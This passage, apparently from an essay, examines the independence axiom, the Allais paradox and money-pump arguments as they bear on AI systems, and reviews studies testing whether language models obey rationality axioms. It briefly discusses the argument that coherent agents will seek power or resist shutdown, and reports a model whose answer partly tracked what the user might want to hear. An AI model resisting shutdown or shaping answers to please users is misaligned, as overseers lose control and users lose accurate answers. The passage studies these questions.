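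Redescription can go no further than treating each outcome as a whole history. Under that description, Allais's choices no longer conflict with the independence axiom, and neither does almost any other pattern of real choices.

This is a problem for the argument about AI, which has to define outcomes the same way throughout. If outcomes are amounts of money, the agent the trader exploits clearly loses, but only an agent that cares about nothing but money has to mind. If outcomes are histories, every agent counts as an expected utility maximiser, but then we can't infer from this that an agent will seek power or resist being shut down.

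A defender can reply that money, time and computing power are useful for nearly every goal. A system that keeps wasting them will do worse at most things, however we describe its outcomes. This is a good reply when the waste is large and achieves nothing. It doesn't apply to a system that gives up a little of a good to distribute it fairly, since that system gets fairness in return.

When a person chooses, we can try to settle how to describe the outcomes by finding out their reasons. A machine's designers partly settle the description when they specify its objective, and users add to it with their instructions. Training may also leave the system with concerns that nobody chose. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* presents a theory in which an outcome includes what would have happened under other decisions. A designer who wants a system to care about missed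 opportunities could use this theory. Rewarding the system only for the current state of the world rules out such concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a reward can't express preferences about how events unfold over time. For example, it can't distinguish a patient who lost a fair draw from one whom nobody considered.

### Sen's reasons in a machine

Sen's psychological reasons depend on feelings such as hope and anxiety. A system without these feelings has no reasons of this kind itself, but it may act for someone who has the feelings. An assistant that plans the evening for the person waiting for a letter will plan badly if it ignores how disappointed they will feel after missing a prize and how relieved after escaping a summons. The assistant can consider these feelings and still obey independence, because the user's mood is part of the outcome.

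A user who values certainty for its own sake is a harder case. If the assistant adopts this user's attitude to risk and makes each choice afresh, a trader can exploit it at the user's expense. If its developers built it to stick to its plans, it can give the user what they want more reliably than the user could alone.

When a machine makes the choice, reasons of fairness still apply, but reasons of agency may not. Suppose a hospital program must assign a single dose to one of two patients with equal claims. The doctor with one dose didn't want to be the one to pick. A program presumably has no such reluctance, though the hospital may not want a machine to judge between two patients' lives. But the hospital owes the patients fairness whether a doctor or a program assigns the dose.

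A program that only maximises the expected number of lives saved will rank picking a patient and drawing lots equally. It may then break the tie by something irrelevant, such as the order of names in a database. If many hospitals run the same program, people near the top of the list will be picked everywhere. The designers therefore have to require a draw explicitly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A rule about drawing lots would fit well among the norms for allocating medicine.

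Computers usually draw lots with a formula that turns a starting number into a series of random-looking ones, so the starting number fixes the result. Such a draw may not be fair if fairness requires objective chances, as Bradley and Stefánsson's account suggests. But if fairness requires only a procedure that favours neither patient, the draw is fair as long as nobody can predict or choose the starting number.

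A person's reasons for avoiding information can become instructions to an artificial agent. Someone who has declined a test for Huntington's disease might tell an assistant that manages their medical records not to open a result that arrives by mistake. The assistant could use the result to give better advice, but that advice might reveal the result, for instance if the assistant suddenly recommended different insurance. An instruction not to open the result is therefore safer than an instruction not to reveal it. To follow it, the assistant only has to treat the user's finding out as a bad outcome, so, as in the human case, the wish for ignorance gives it no reason to violate independence.

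### Testing the axioms on language models

Early tests of rationality in language models measured whether a model could find the right answer, not what it preferred. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. GPT-4 Turbo did best, and models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) couldn't reliably beat random guessing. These results are long out of date.

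*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families comply with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Across families and sizes, "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, complied more often than models that answer immediately. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without this step often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

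To test independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, and then between mixtures of each with the same third lottery. The score was the proportion of cases in which the model's preference stayed the same after the mixing. Here is one of their pairs of mixtures.

| | 67% | 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $30 | $10 |
| Option B | $20 | $10 |

In the prompt, Tak and colleagues also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, because they needed to know in advance which lottery it would rank higher. The test therefore measures how well a model pursues a goal it was given, not whether its own preferences satisfy independence.

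This pair would also not detect people who violate the axiom in the usual way. Option A pays at least as much as Option B in every case, so anyone who likes money prefers it. Buchak's cautious agent, with utility proportional to money, makes Allais's choices but still prefers A, which it values at 10 + 0.67² × 20, or about 19, to B, which it values at about 14.5.

Other parts of the same study better show what models do by default. Without instructions to maximise anything, Qwen3 in thinking mode chose between sure amounts and gambles almost entirely by their average payoff. Its answers fitted a utility function close to a straight line, with almost no distortion of the probabilities. If that carried over to Allais's problem, Qwen3 would choose Gambles 2 and 4, which have the higher average payoffs, and so obey independence.

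A prompt can easily change the default behavior. When Qwen3 was asked to act afraid, it almost never gambled. The curve that best fit its choices then gave even high probabilities a low weight, much as Buchak's agent does when it squares them. An agent that really weighted probabilities this way would violate independence. But the model's written reasoning mentioned the instruction to act afraid, so it may only have been playing a part.

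Tak and colleagues also gave models a choice between a bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and the same bet on an urn with unknown proportions. Most of the models nearly always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people do. This resembles Ellsberg's result but doesn't yet show a violation of the sure-thing principle. Only red wins in the bets they describe, so a model might treat the unknown urn as containing fewer red balls. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to offer a bet on the other colour.

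The clearest opportunity for a trader came from a gap between buying and selling prices, not from a violation of independence. When asked to price household items such as mugs and notebooks, the smallest Qwen3 model was willing, on average, to sell an item for $5.17 and to buy one for $7.89. A trader could therefore buy an item from the model and sell it back for an average profit of $2.72. The model only stated these prices, and no trades took place. Still, this money pump is simpler than any in Gustafsson's book, and the same model did well on the axioms in its thinking mode.

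Tak and colleagues worked with small models, while Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model chose between investments described by their average return and spread, and had to answer with a single letter without first reasoning in writing. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Their choices satisfied transitivity and continuity almost perfectly, but changing the order of the options or adding a clearly inferior one could change how strongly they preferred one investment to another. Adding an inferior option tests the condition on menus, not the independence axiom, so we can't tell from this study whether these models obey independence.

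Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen level of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the target closely. Developers can therefore set a model's attitude to risk, so one model's answers are weaker evidence about capable systems in general.

### What an Allais pattern would show

Even a model that made Allais's choices might not have preferences that violate independence. It could have gaps in its preferences, as on Levi's account, or it could be choosing partly at random. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses how randomness affects a close relative of Allais's problem. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. A review found evidence of this reversal in 78% of 143 studies, but randomness alone can produce it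 in an agent that maximises expected utility.

Suppose such an agent prefers the sure prize but, because of random errors, picks it only 90% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors become more common. Under the standard formula for random choice, the agent picks the safer option only 63% of the time. It switches from safe to risky in 0.90 × 0.37, or about 33%, of paired choices, and from risky to safe in only 0.10 × 0.63, or about 6%. An observer could easily mistake this imbalance for a systematic violation of independence.

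Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's choices follow the same formula when it samples its answers at random, as it does in many applications. Tak and colleagues avoided the problem by always taking the model's most likely answer.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter either. Tak and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its written reasoning alternated between answering "Indifferent", because it couldn't receive money, and choosing $30, because the user might expect that. If a model's answer to even such an easy question depends partly on a guess about what the user wants to hear, its explanation of an Allais pattern would be weak evidence about how it distinguishes outcomes.

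A better test would offer the model Allais's pairs many times, in both orders and without a stated goal. Researchers could then put it in the trader's tree and see whether it pays the fee, takes L or keeps its million. This would at least distinguish violators that a trader can exploit from those that keep to their plans, which one-step questions can't do.
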